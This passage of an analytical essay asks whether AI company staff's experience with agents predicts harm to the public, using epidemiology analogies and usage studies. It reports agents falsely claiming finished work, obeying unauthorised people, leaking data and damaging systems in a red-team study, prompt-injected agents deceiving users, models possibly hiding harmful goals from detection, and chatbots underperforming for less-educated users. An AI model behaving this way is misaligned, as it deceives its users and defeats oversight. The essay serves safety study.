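The effects multiply. If all the insiders in the example were experts, all members of the public were novices, and these percentages held for every kind of work, the public would suffer more than 500 times as much harm per task. These figures are invented too, but they show that two differences that sound moderate can combine into a very large one.

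Catching errors also weakens the record itself if people don't report what they fix. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions when a study reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three answers only the question about numbers. If each error has a probability *d* of entering the record, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean run becomes

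$$\frac{3}{dn}$$

If experts report only the 5 per cent of errors that get past them, *d* = 0.05 and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 60/*n*. A company with 100,000 clean tasks could then rule out only error rates above 60 in 100,000, rather than all those above 3 in 100,000.

### The healthy worker effect

Illness makes it harder to get and keep a job, so working people are healthier on average than the general population. Their death rates can look low even when the job is harming them. Epidemiologists have recognised this since 1885 and call it the healthy worker effect. The California countertop company discussed earlier is an example, as some of the sickest workers had already left.

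*Quantification of the healthy worker effect* (Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues, 2011) measured this effect among Danish electricians, chosen because their trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease. Men who were working as electricians both at the start of the study and two years later died at 0.60 times the rate of other Danish men. Men who were electricians at the start but not two years later died at 1.90 times the rate of other Danish men. Electrical work is unlikely to have caused either result. Electricians who went on long-term sick leave were far less likely to return to the trade, and almost 16 times as likely to die in the following year as those still working in it.

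An effect of this size can hide a serious hazard. Suppose a job raises the death rate by half among workers who would otherwise die at 0.60 times the general rate. Their rate would then be 0.90 times the general rate, and the job would still look slightly good for them. Firefighting may be a real example. *Mortality and life expectancy of professional fire fighters in Hamburg, Germany* found a death rate about 20 per cent below that of the general population and attributed the difference partly to the selection of healthy recruits.

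The Danish researchers could remove most of the distortion. Electricians died at the same rate as carpenters and bricklayers. They also died at about the same rate as the general population when the researchers counted only deaths three or more years after the year of employment. Comparing workers with one another can correct for employers hiring healthier people, but according to *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, a paper on medical radiation staff, it does not correct for workers continuing to leave as they become ill.

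Selection could similarly make an AI company's record look better than it should. The company selects for technical skill when it hires, and its staff may stop giving an agent the tasks it does badly. A log of current use would then contain mostly tasks that the agent does well, just as a list of current electricians contains mostly healthy men. A fairer count would include the tasks that people tried once and abandoned.

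### Toxicology's tenfold allowance

Toxicologists have long had to set limits for people who were not in their studies. In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed setting limits by dividing the highest dose that had no effect on laboratory animals by 100. Later toxicologists interpreted the 100 as two factors of ten, one for the difference between animals and people and one for the differences among people. The World Health Organization has since split the second factor into two factors of 3.16, which multiply to ten. One covers differences in how people's bodies absorb, break down and remove a chemical, and the other covers differences in how strongly their tissues react to it.

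European regulators kept the tenfold factor in October 2026. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) applies it to doses from human studies when there are no better data about the chemical. Assessors may use a smaller factor if the studies covered people who varied in traits such as age, ethnic group and health. The guidance also calls for an international group to re-examine the evidence behind the factors.

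Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered*, argue that a safety factor of ten is too small to cover the differences between people. They cite a World Health Organization analysis in which protecting all but the most sensitive 1 per cent could require a factor of up to 42, even though most of the data came from healthy adults. California used a factor of 60 for benzene after studies of Chinese workers revealed large genetic differences in how they processed it, and the state's benzene limit is 70 per cent lower than the federal one.

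Defenders of the factor point to the dose it is applied to. According to *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, people can differ in sensitivity by hundreds of times, but assessors start with a dose from the more sensitive part of the range, so dividing it by ten covers much more than a tenfold spread. This defence is good where the study included sensitive people but weaker where the only evidence comes from healthy workers, and insiders seem closer to the second case.

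The tenfold factor comes from studies of bodies and chemicals, so there is no reason to expect it to suit AI agents. It allows for people who react more strongly to the same chemical, not for exposures that the study left out. In the invented example, ten times the insiders' failure rate is 10.9 per 100,000, less than a third of the public's rate.

### When insider evidence does transfer

Insiders and the public will always differ in some way, and anyone can list the differences. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer listing such "threats" to stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over, partly because listing threats makes them look prudent. Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what. If the causes that produce a result work the same way in both populations, the result can transfer even though the populations differ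 in other ways.

Once engineers knew how the counter in the Therac-25's program made it skip a safety check, they did not need accident figures from each hospital, because every machine running that program had the fault. Knowing the mechanism can even make up for a complete lack of overlap between insiders' exposure and that of workers or consumers. Chemists knew that radium resembles calcium. Anyone who knew this and saw the women licking their brushes could have predicted, before any painter fell ill, that radium would end up in the painters' bones.

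Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, tested this kind of extrapolation. They used a trial that texted people an offer of either a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections or a test at a clinic. Among the men, 53 per cent of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21 per cent of those offered the clinic. They then set aside the trial's data on women and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 per cent of the patients were female.

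To include women in the prediction, the researchers added a range of plausible differences to the men's results. In practice, these differences could come from other studies, experts or a model of each step, such as whether someone reads the message and orders the kit. Using the men's results unchanged would have meant assuming, with complete certainty, that sex makes no difference. Leaving women out would have answered a different question, and the clinic would still have had to decide what to offer them.

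The method gave accurate answers when the outside information was accurate. But the researchers took this information from the women's data they had set aside. The test therefore shows that good knowledge of a mechanism can replace missing data, but not that such knowledge is easy to get.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the record of earlier models as evidence about the new one, on the grounds that similar causes produce similar behavior. If earlier models had consistently pursued harmful goals across many kinds of work, their wide use should have produced warning signs. None appeared, and Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor in training and ability, so the company considers such goals very unlikely in the new model. The report limits this argument to cases where the models are similar, people can observe the earlier one's behavior, and researchers have actively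 looked for problems. It also acknowledges that a model trying to avoid detection might leave a clean record.

The company considers its case weaker for a model that adopts a harmful goal only in a few situations, because the evidence then depends on which situations the company tested. This is another example of the overlap problem, since coding can reveal a goal that affects all of a model's work but not one that appears only when the model handles benefit claims.

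METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Weeks of public use without a major incident would have been weak evidence about behaviour in those evaluations unless the same behaviour also tended to appear in everyday work.

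A failure that insiders find is more likely to apply to customers than a clean record is. OpenAI explains that the persistence that helps its long-running model solve hard problems also makes it more likely to take actions nobody wanted. Customers who give the model long tasks get the same persistence, so the staff's bad experiences are a useful warning. Similarly, Anthropic found the same two tendencies, biased reasoning and recklessness, across its separate cybersecurity incidents, which suggests a cause that could operate elsewhere.

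A failure among insiders is a warning to the public if its cause is present in the public's version of the agent and in the way they use it. For a clean record among insiders to suggest that the public is safe, the insiders' work must also be capable of triggering the failure, and somebody must notice and record it when it happens.

An AI agent might get benefit claims wrong because it fills gaps in its information with guesses. Programmers who use the same agent would probably see it guess too, for example by inventing a file name, so if they never do, claimants have some reassurance. But years of faultless coding are no evidence that the agent has the benefit rules right.

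## Usage data: how AI company staff and the public use agents

The benefit-claims example used invented shares for each kind of work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some real shares from their own product logs. Their staff run far more agents than customers do and use them for a wider range of office work. The logs show much less about which mistakes people catch or what happens after a session ends.

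### What people use agents for

The most direct comparison concerns Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) divides Codex users into people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. All the authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. Software classified the requests, so the researchers did not read anyone's messages.

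The table gives their figures for June 2026. Output tokens are the fragments of text a model produces, and a skill is a saved set of instructions an agent can reuse.

| Measure | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Share of output tokens from Codex, not ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
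| Codex users who ran only one agent at a time that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Very few people with personal accounts had used Codex, so those who had are unlikely to be typical consumers. Most people probably first use an OpenAI agent inside ChatGPT, where 21.9 per cent of turns (each turn being one request and the work that follows it) used a tool such as web browsing. The study's comparison of tasks excludes ChatGPT.

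The most common tasks in all three groups involved software. Business customers concentrated on writing and understanding code, while OpenAI's staff did more research and also used Codex for recruiting, sales and planning. This reverses the pattern in the invented example, where insiders did almost nothing but coding.

The staff's broader use is recent, though. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. It produced about 20 per cent of their output tokens by early April and 75 per cent within another month, so by June the company had only a few months' experience of heavy agent use in those jobs. These staff are also still doing OpenAI's work, such as sorting job applications. People probably keep personal matters such as debts and divorces off an employer's account, so the staff's tasks could be varied and still include nothing like a benefit claim.

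Anthropic's customers also use agents mainly for software. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field the paper names accounted for more than a few per cent.

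Counting actions exaggerates coding's share of jobs, a limitation acknowledged in the study, because one coding job can involve dozens of edits. If coding jobs averaged 20 actions and other jobs averaged five, coding could make up half of all actions but only a fifth of jobs.

The mix of uses also depends on the product. Johnston and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2025) found people using a browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, for shopping, travel and learning as well as for work. *How are AI agents used?* notes that even there, most use came from knowledge-intensive occupations.

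In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent used Claude for debugging every day. Debugging also made up about half of non-technical employees' use of Claude Code. Anthropic sorted the transcripts by type of coding task, with no category for everyday tasks such as booking a holiday, so the study can't show whether staff use agents for them.

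### Amount of use, spending limits and model strength

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile used about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running continuously. More than a quarter of staff had at least five agents running at once at some point in the week.

Anthropic's staff work in a similar way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the agents employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the same study.

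Such heavy use probably exposes insiders to some failures that most customers can't encounter yet. For example, two agents working on the same files may overwrite each other's changes, which can't happen to someone who runs one agent at a time.

OpenAI's staff have no limit on how much they can use agents. Customers have to choose a plan and may watch the bill, so they might stop an agent early or skip a second check of its work. Johnston and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, and they can't separate the effect of cost from the effects of training and encouragement at work, which OpenAI's staff also had plenty of.

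AI company staff get stronger models before the public does, and this head start may now give them a larger advantage than it used to. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). At that rate, getting a model six weeks early puts staff as far ahead of the public as getting it twelve weeks early would have before.

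The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check it closely because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some of these differences may be temporary. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's own use in the second half of 2025 looked much like business customers' use in mid-2026. People with personal accounts are also attempting bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of them gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the figure was 25.6 per cent. OpenAI's experience from 2025 may therefore be a fair guide to the problems businesses have now,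 at least in software.

### Supervision and permissions

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user turned this off. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users checked fewer steps in advance but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent.

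That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs that need more correction, according to the study. People who had bad experiences early on may also have given up before their 750th session, much as sick electricians leave the trade. And Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly about programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone whose agent writes legal letters has no such test, however experienced they are.

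Anthropic's staff have loosened their supervision too. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times a person intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The study gives no matching figure for customers. Their 9 per cent is a rate per turn, so we can't compare it with these counts per session.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions may not protect people much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show whether users are careful. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves 97 per cent of them may have refused every dangerous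 one or none.

Auto mode lets the agent proceed without asking for approval, and Anthropic found that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. It is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Beginners on those plans therefore start by giving the agent a degree of freedom similar to what experienced users chose in fewer than half of their sessions at the time of the earlier study. However, Anthropic designed auto mode to be safer than switching approvals off.

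For agents that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic had to rely on Claude to classify each tool call. Claude classified 80 per cent of calls as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73 per cent as having a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. The true figures for human involvement may be lower, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

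Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Even a reversible action does harm if the user can't undo it. Neither this study nor OpenAI's measures how many users keep earlier copies of their files, or how many could read an agent's log to see what it did.

Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. Such a choice is more useful to an engineer than to someone who can't judge the options.

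*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports on 31 people who were observed trying two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match what participants expected, and the agents lacked the awareness of their own thinking that good collaboration requires. The study was small, tested products from 2025 and had no comparison group of AI company staff.

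### Silent repair

Staff who use agents all day can't report every mistake they fix, so unreported fixes are probably a normal part of the work. Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff illustrates well how they happen.

Engineers choose which work to delegate before the agent starts. They told the interviewers that they gave Claude jobs they could easily check, or jobs where quality hardly mattered, such as throwaway research code. They kept most design decisions for themselves, along with some work that depended on knowing their team's code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of their work. The agent's record therefore leaves out any failures it might have had on the work they kept.

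Engineers see other errors on the screen and deal with them there. Some engineers spent longer on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to debug and clean up its code. Members of the public who use Claude Code also correct its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Johnston and colleagues also cite SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions by open-source programmers, which showed substantial correction by users.

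Skilled users may also prevent errors by giving better instructions. Anthropic's study of autonomy cites research by Sarkar (2025) in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. If experience only made developers better at spotting mistakes, they would probably accept less of it.

According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. Agents may now write code as well as the engineers do. But engineers can only reverse code that somebody has already accepted, so the rates could also match if agents made more errors and people fixed them before accepting the code.

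When a user corrects an agent by interrupting it or making a follow-up request, the exchange stays in the transcript, where the company's software can find it even if the user never files a report. The agent's log does not include corrections typed into a text editor after the session, or tasks that the engineer decided not to hand over. These studies do not estimate what share of errors goes unreported, so they provide no measured figure to compare with the 5 per cent reporting rate used earlier to show how silent repair weakens the rule of three.

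The staff study also has weaknesses. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, their answers were not anonymous, and they were judging their employer's product. They were using models from August 2025, and their habits have probably changed since. The Decoder reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and one employee had not written any code for about five months.

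People may not be able to check that much work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for people. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions to this waiting, but according to the Korean summary, waiting took up about 80 per cent of session time.

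Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing. The share of work spent managing agents has risen from 10 to 22 per cent, according to the Korean summary. A customer with one agent and no programming experience is unlikely to build such tools.

Several engineers in the 2025 study also worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. If insiders read less of the agents' work and get worse at judging it, they will fix fewer errors, and their experience will be more like the public's in this respect. The company would then record more of the agents' failures, but only because more of them had done damage.

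### Why not just watch the public?

A good objection to worrying so much about what insiders experience is that an AI company can study its customers' experience directly. William Bailey, who sold Radithor, had no way of following what it did to most of the people who drank it. An AI company runs its models on computers it controls, and its customers' requests pass through them. If thousands of customers use its models for benefit claims, it doesn't need an employee who has a claim. It can find those requests in its logs, count how often users complain or start again, and compare the result with coding. This would fill the gap in the benefit-claims example with evidence from the people at risk.

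The samples are also very large. If a failure is recognisable from a single tool call and never appears in 998,481 random calls, the rule of three puts its rate below about 3 in a million. A company could notice a new problem within days and change the model for everyone, whereas Argonne's researchers were still tracing dial painters decades after they left their jobs. Outsiders can also take part. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR.

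The objection is right about failures that are frequent and obvious to the user at the time, because a company can learn about them from its customers even if none of its staff has encountered one. The objection is much weaker for harm that appears later. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether some of the riskiest actions in its sample were real or tests. It also can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so it may see each step of a job without seeing the whole job go wrong.

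Suppose an agent fills in a benefit claim incorrectly. The claimant may thank it and log off, then receive a refusal six weeks later. The log would still show a satisfied user. Having a model review the log might not help either, because a model that got the benefit rules wrong when filling in the form could easily get them wrong again when checking it.

Harm to bystanders is even harder to see. If a landlord's AI agent sends an eviction notice to a tenant who has paid the rent, the tenant may not have an account with the AI company or know which company to complain to. The log might contain the notice but no record of the payment.

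Privacy rules limit what companies can learn from their logs. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, and their system dropped any group of actions shared by too few customers. Dropping these groups protects people with unusual problems from being identified, but it also removes rare uses, which insiders are least likely to have tried. OpenAI estimated the difficulty of people's tasks from a 0.1 per cent sample of personal accounts whose users had agreed to let it train on their data. The sample excludes people who refused, and they may well use agents for more sensitive things.

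A company's usage data covers only its own customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and the developer may receive no record of what it does. *How are AI agents used?* notes that most usage studies cover American platforms and that there is little evidence about Chinese or other platforms.

Companies could learn more by contacting people after an agent finishes a job. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not been able to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. To learn about them, it began a survey in April that asks how people think AI is changing their work and opportunities. To find the failed benefit claims, the company would need to ask claimants what the benefits office decided.

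## Experiments that give the same AI system to different users

An experiment can keep the system and the task the same and change only the user. Researchers can't isolate the user's effect from usage logs, because AI company staff and the public also have different tasks, model versions and agent permissions.

Ideally, researchers would give staff and members of the public the same agent and the same tasks. The available experiments use substitutes for the staff, such as a model working alone, a simulated customer or an experienced programmer. Several also test chatbots that only give answers, so any harm depends on what the user does next.

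### Medical questions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They first tested three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) on the scenarios without human users. The chatbots identified the conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent.

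The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned some to use a chatbot, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing actions and worse at identifying conditions, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated).

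Much of the loss happened during the conversation. One participant with the symptoms of a bleed on the brain mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly recommended going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. A doctor testing the chatbot would probably know that "worst headache ever" is a warning sign and type it without thinking, so they might never see the bad advice.

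The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that the chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions that users struggled to tell apart. These explanations are less certain than the main result, because the team studied only about 30 conversations in detail. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a patient still has to know which details to mention.

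The trial compared the public with chatbots working alone, not with experts. Experts don't always use chatbots well either. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the chatbot did well alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors whose work included assessing skin conditions. Each worked through 16 questions with a model, and the invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on some of the false answers. The earlier invented example, in which experts caught 95 per cent of errors, may therefore overstate experts' ability to catch them, at least in medicine.

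### Real and simulated customers

Developers often test agents on simulated customers, which are language models instructed to ask for something, such as a refund. Simulations are cheap and easy to repeat, but a simulated customer may be much easier to serve than a real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested one customer-service agent, built on GPT-5.2, on 165 airline and shopping tasks. In one condition 451 people played the customers, and in the others 31 language models did. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most favourable simulator.

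The simulators gave more information at once than people did and complained less. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, and 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. An agent used only with simulated customers like these has little exposure to vague or irritated ones.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared different groups of real people on 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with about 40 people in most age groups. Each person did four tasks. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

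| Age of customer | Standard American English | AAVE | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, experience with AI and other factors. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its figure is the least certain. Because the researchers selected people by race and dialect together, dialect may not explain the whole gap. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded 43.5 to 46.2 per cent of the time, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

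The simulated customers' average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50 per cent, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, from 0 to 100 per cent success. A developer who looked only at that average would have been almost right about speakers of Standard American English but overestimated the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than ten points.

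The average also hid errors in both directions. American participants succeeded in 30.8 per cent of the tasks that simulated customers had always failed, but in only 39 per cent of those that simulated customers had completed 60 per cent of the time. Part of the first gap is probably chance. The researchers ran each task five times to measure its difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Chance does not explain the second gap well. The same simulator succeeded in 67.8 per cent of all the shopping tasks, so its success rate on those it had completed 60 per cent of the time would be more likely to rise than fall if they were run again.

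Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. They blamed the user alone in 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated customers. Real customers misunderstood instructions or asked for only part of what they needed. A developer might not count these as failures of the agent, even when a customer has returned the wrong shoes as a result. As with fast typing on the Therac-25, the problem arises when people use the system in a way its makers may not have tried.

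Both experiments measured success with an automatic test, whose results often differed from the customers' judgements. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the test to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The experiments' success rates are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many customers got what they wanted.

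An AI system may also treat people differently because of what it infers about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), every chatbot tested gave worse answers to users who appeared to have less education or weaker English, and the effect was greatest for users who appeared to have both. Claude also withheld information more often from users who appeared less educated. These models are old too, but the same behavior could mislead staff who test a system. A well-educated engineer who types the same question as a customer might get a better answer if the model has picked up other clues about who is asking.

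### Building software without reading the code

"Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. It lets people who can't program build working software, but a program can work and still be unsafe. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents without human users and found that more than 70 per cent of the working code they wrote had flaws an attacker could exploit.

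Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students make small web applications with the same AI tool, which hid the code. Students who knew more computer science built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The first correlation accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between students. The graders judged what the applications visibly did, not whether they were secure.

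Experience seems to help less with security. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers through a freelancing site and asked them to write a login system and a page for saving web links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked the 138 working programs for five common security flaws.

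Participants avoided an average of 1.81 of the five flaws without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but these differences were not statistically significant. About five more years of programming experience raised the odds of avoiding each flaw by 43 per cent according to the paper's text, but by 23 per cent according to its table. Programming experience correlated only weakly with the security score, at 0.2. Previous security experience didn't help, and people without any scored slightly higher on average.

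Several experienced developers said they checked Gemini's output against what they knew. One participant said they trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe. But the statistical analysis combined participants who used Gemini with those who didn't, so it can't show whether experience helps developers catch an AI's mistakes or just helps them write better code.

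Many developers also don't know when their code is unsafe. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants did two security tasks, either with or without an AI assistant, and knew that researchers would check whether their code was secure. Nobody produced a fully secure program, but most people were confident that they had. Among those using AI, only one person recognised that their program was insecure in the first task, and only two did in the second. Less experienced programmers judged their own work less accurately, but this difference could have been due to chance.

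*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied developers using a coding agent on tasks with security problems that the instructions didn't mention. Only two participants caught such problems. They differed in seniority, and only one had trained before AI tools were common. Knowing about the particular kind of flaw and habitually asking the agent about security seemed to matter more than years of experience.

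A likely reason is that people decide whether to check an agent's work by seeing whether it runs. Participants in the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often did this, and said a failure could get them to check properly again. A login page that stores passwords unsafely looks the same as one that stores them safely, so nothing prompts either a beginner or an expert to look again.

Experience should matter more once something has visibly broken. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into an AI tool, hoping it would fix them. In the survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), people at every level of experience knew that AI-written code had limitations but differed in how well they could respond to them. Silent repair is therefore probably most common for visible errors, which skilled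 staff can fix and the public often can't. Staff may be little better off than the public with hidden security flaws, unless a security specialist reviews the code before it is used.

Some protections are easy to use if a person knows about them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that asking for a "production-ready" program and installing a saved set of security instructions greatly reduced the number of exploitable flaws. OpenAI's staff use saved instructions far more than its customers do. But expertise can also cause problems, because agents sometimes followed a detailed, professional-sounding request too literally when it included an insecure design.

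### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

An attacker can take control of an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and the agent may then deceive its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with agents the researchers had compromised in this way. Only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong, and 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. In some of the nine scenarios, technical experts were easier to deceive than other people, apparently because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to its output.

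The 8.6 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how little a clean record may mean for this kind of failure. Suppose that AI company staff noticed such failures at the same rate and reported every one they noticed. After *n* tasks without a report, the upper limit on the failure rate would be

$$\frac{3}{0.086\,n} \approx \frac{35}{n}$$

instead of 3/*n*. The researchers designed these deceptions to be hard to spot, so people should notice ordinary mistakes more often. AI companies also have automated monitors, which don't depend on anyone's attention.

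Supervision can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the designs when they were supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's route through the page and noticed less of everything else.

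### What experts find when they look on purpose

Experts who try to make a system fail can find failures that don't arise in their normal work. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and probing live agents. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine and had an email account, a chat channel, stored files, persistent memory and permission to run commands. Some agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

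The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and damaged the systems they ran on. They also used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In one dispute over confidential information, an agent disabled its own email program without properly checking that the information was gone.

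In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a job when the files or settings showed otherwise. The researchers could discover this by inspecting the machine. If an agent tells a customer that it has deleted a private document as requested, the customer has little reason to check and may not know how.

Deliberately searching for failures is efficient because one example proves that a failure can happen. The search doesn't show how often customers would encounter it, since the researchers were trying to cause trouble and the agents had unusually wide permissions. The paper also lists attacks that failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help fake an email's sender.

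Deliberate searching partly solves the problem of overlap, but what people think to try depends on their work. AI security researchers will naturally try impersonating an agent's owner, while a welfare adviser might try a benefit claim from someone with no fixed address.

Agents often got stuck during setup, and scheduled tasks failed to run. The researchers fixed these problems as they arose and recorded what they did. They installed missing software by hand, restarted jobs or used a separate coding agent to fix the machine. A member of the public with the same software might have given up.

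### Testing with people like the eventual users

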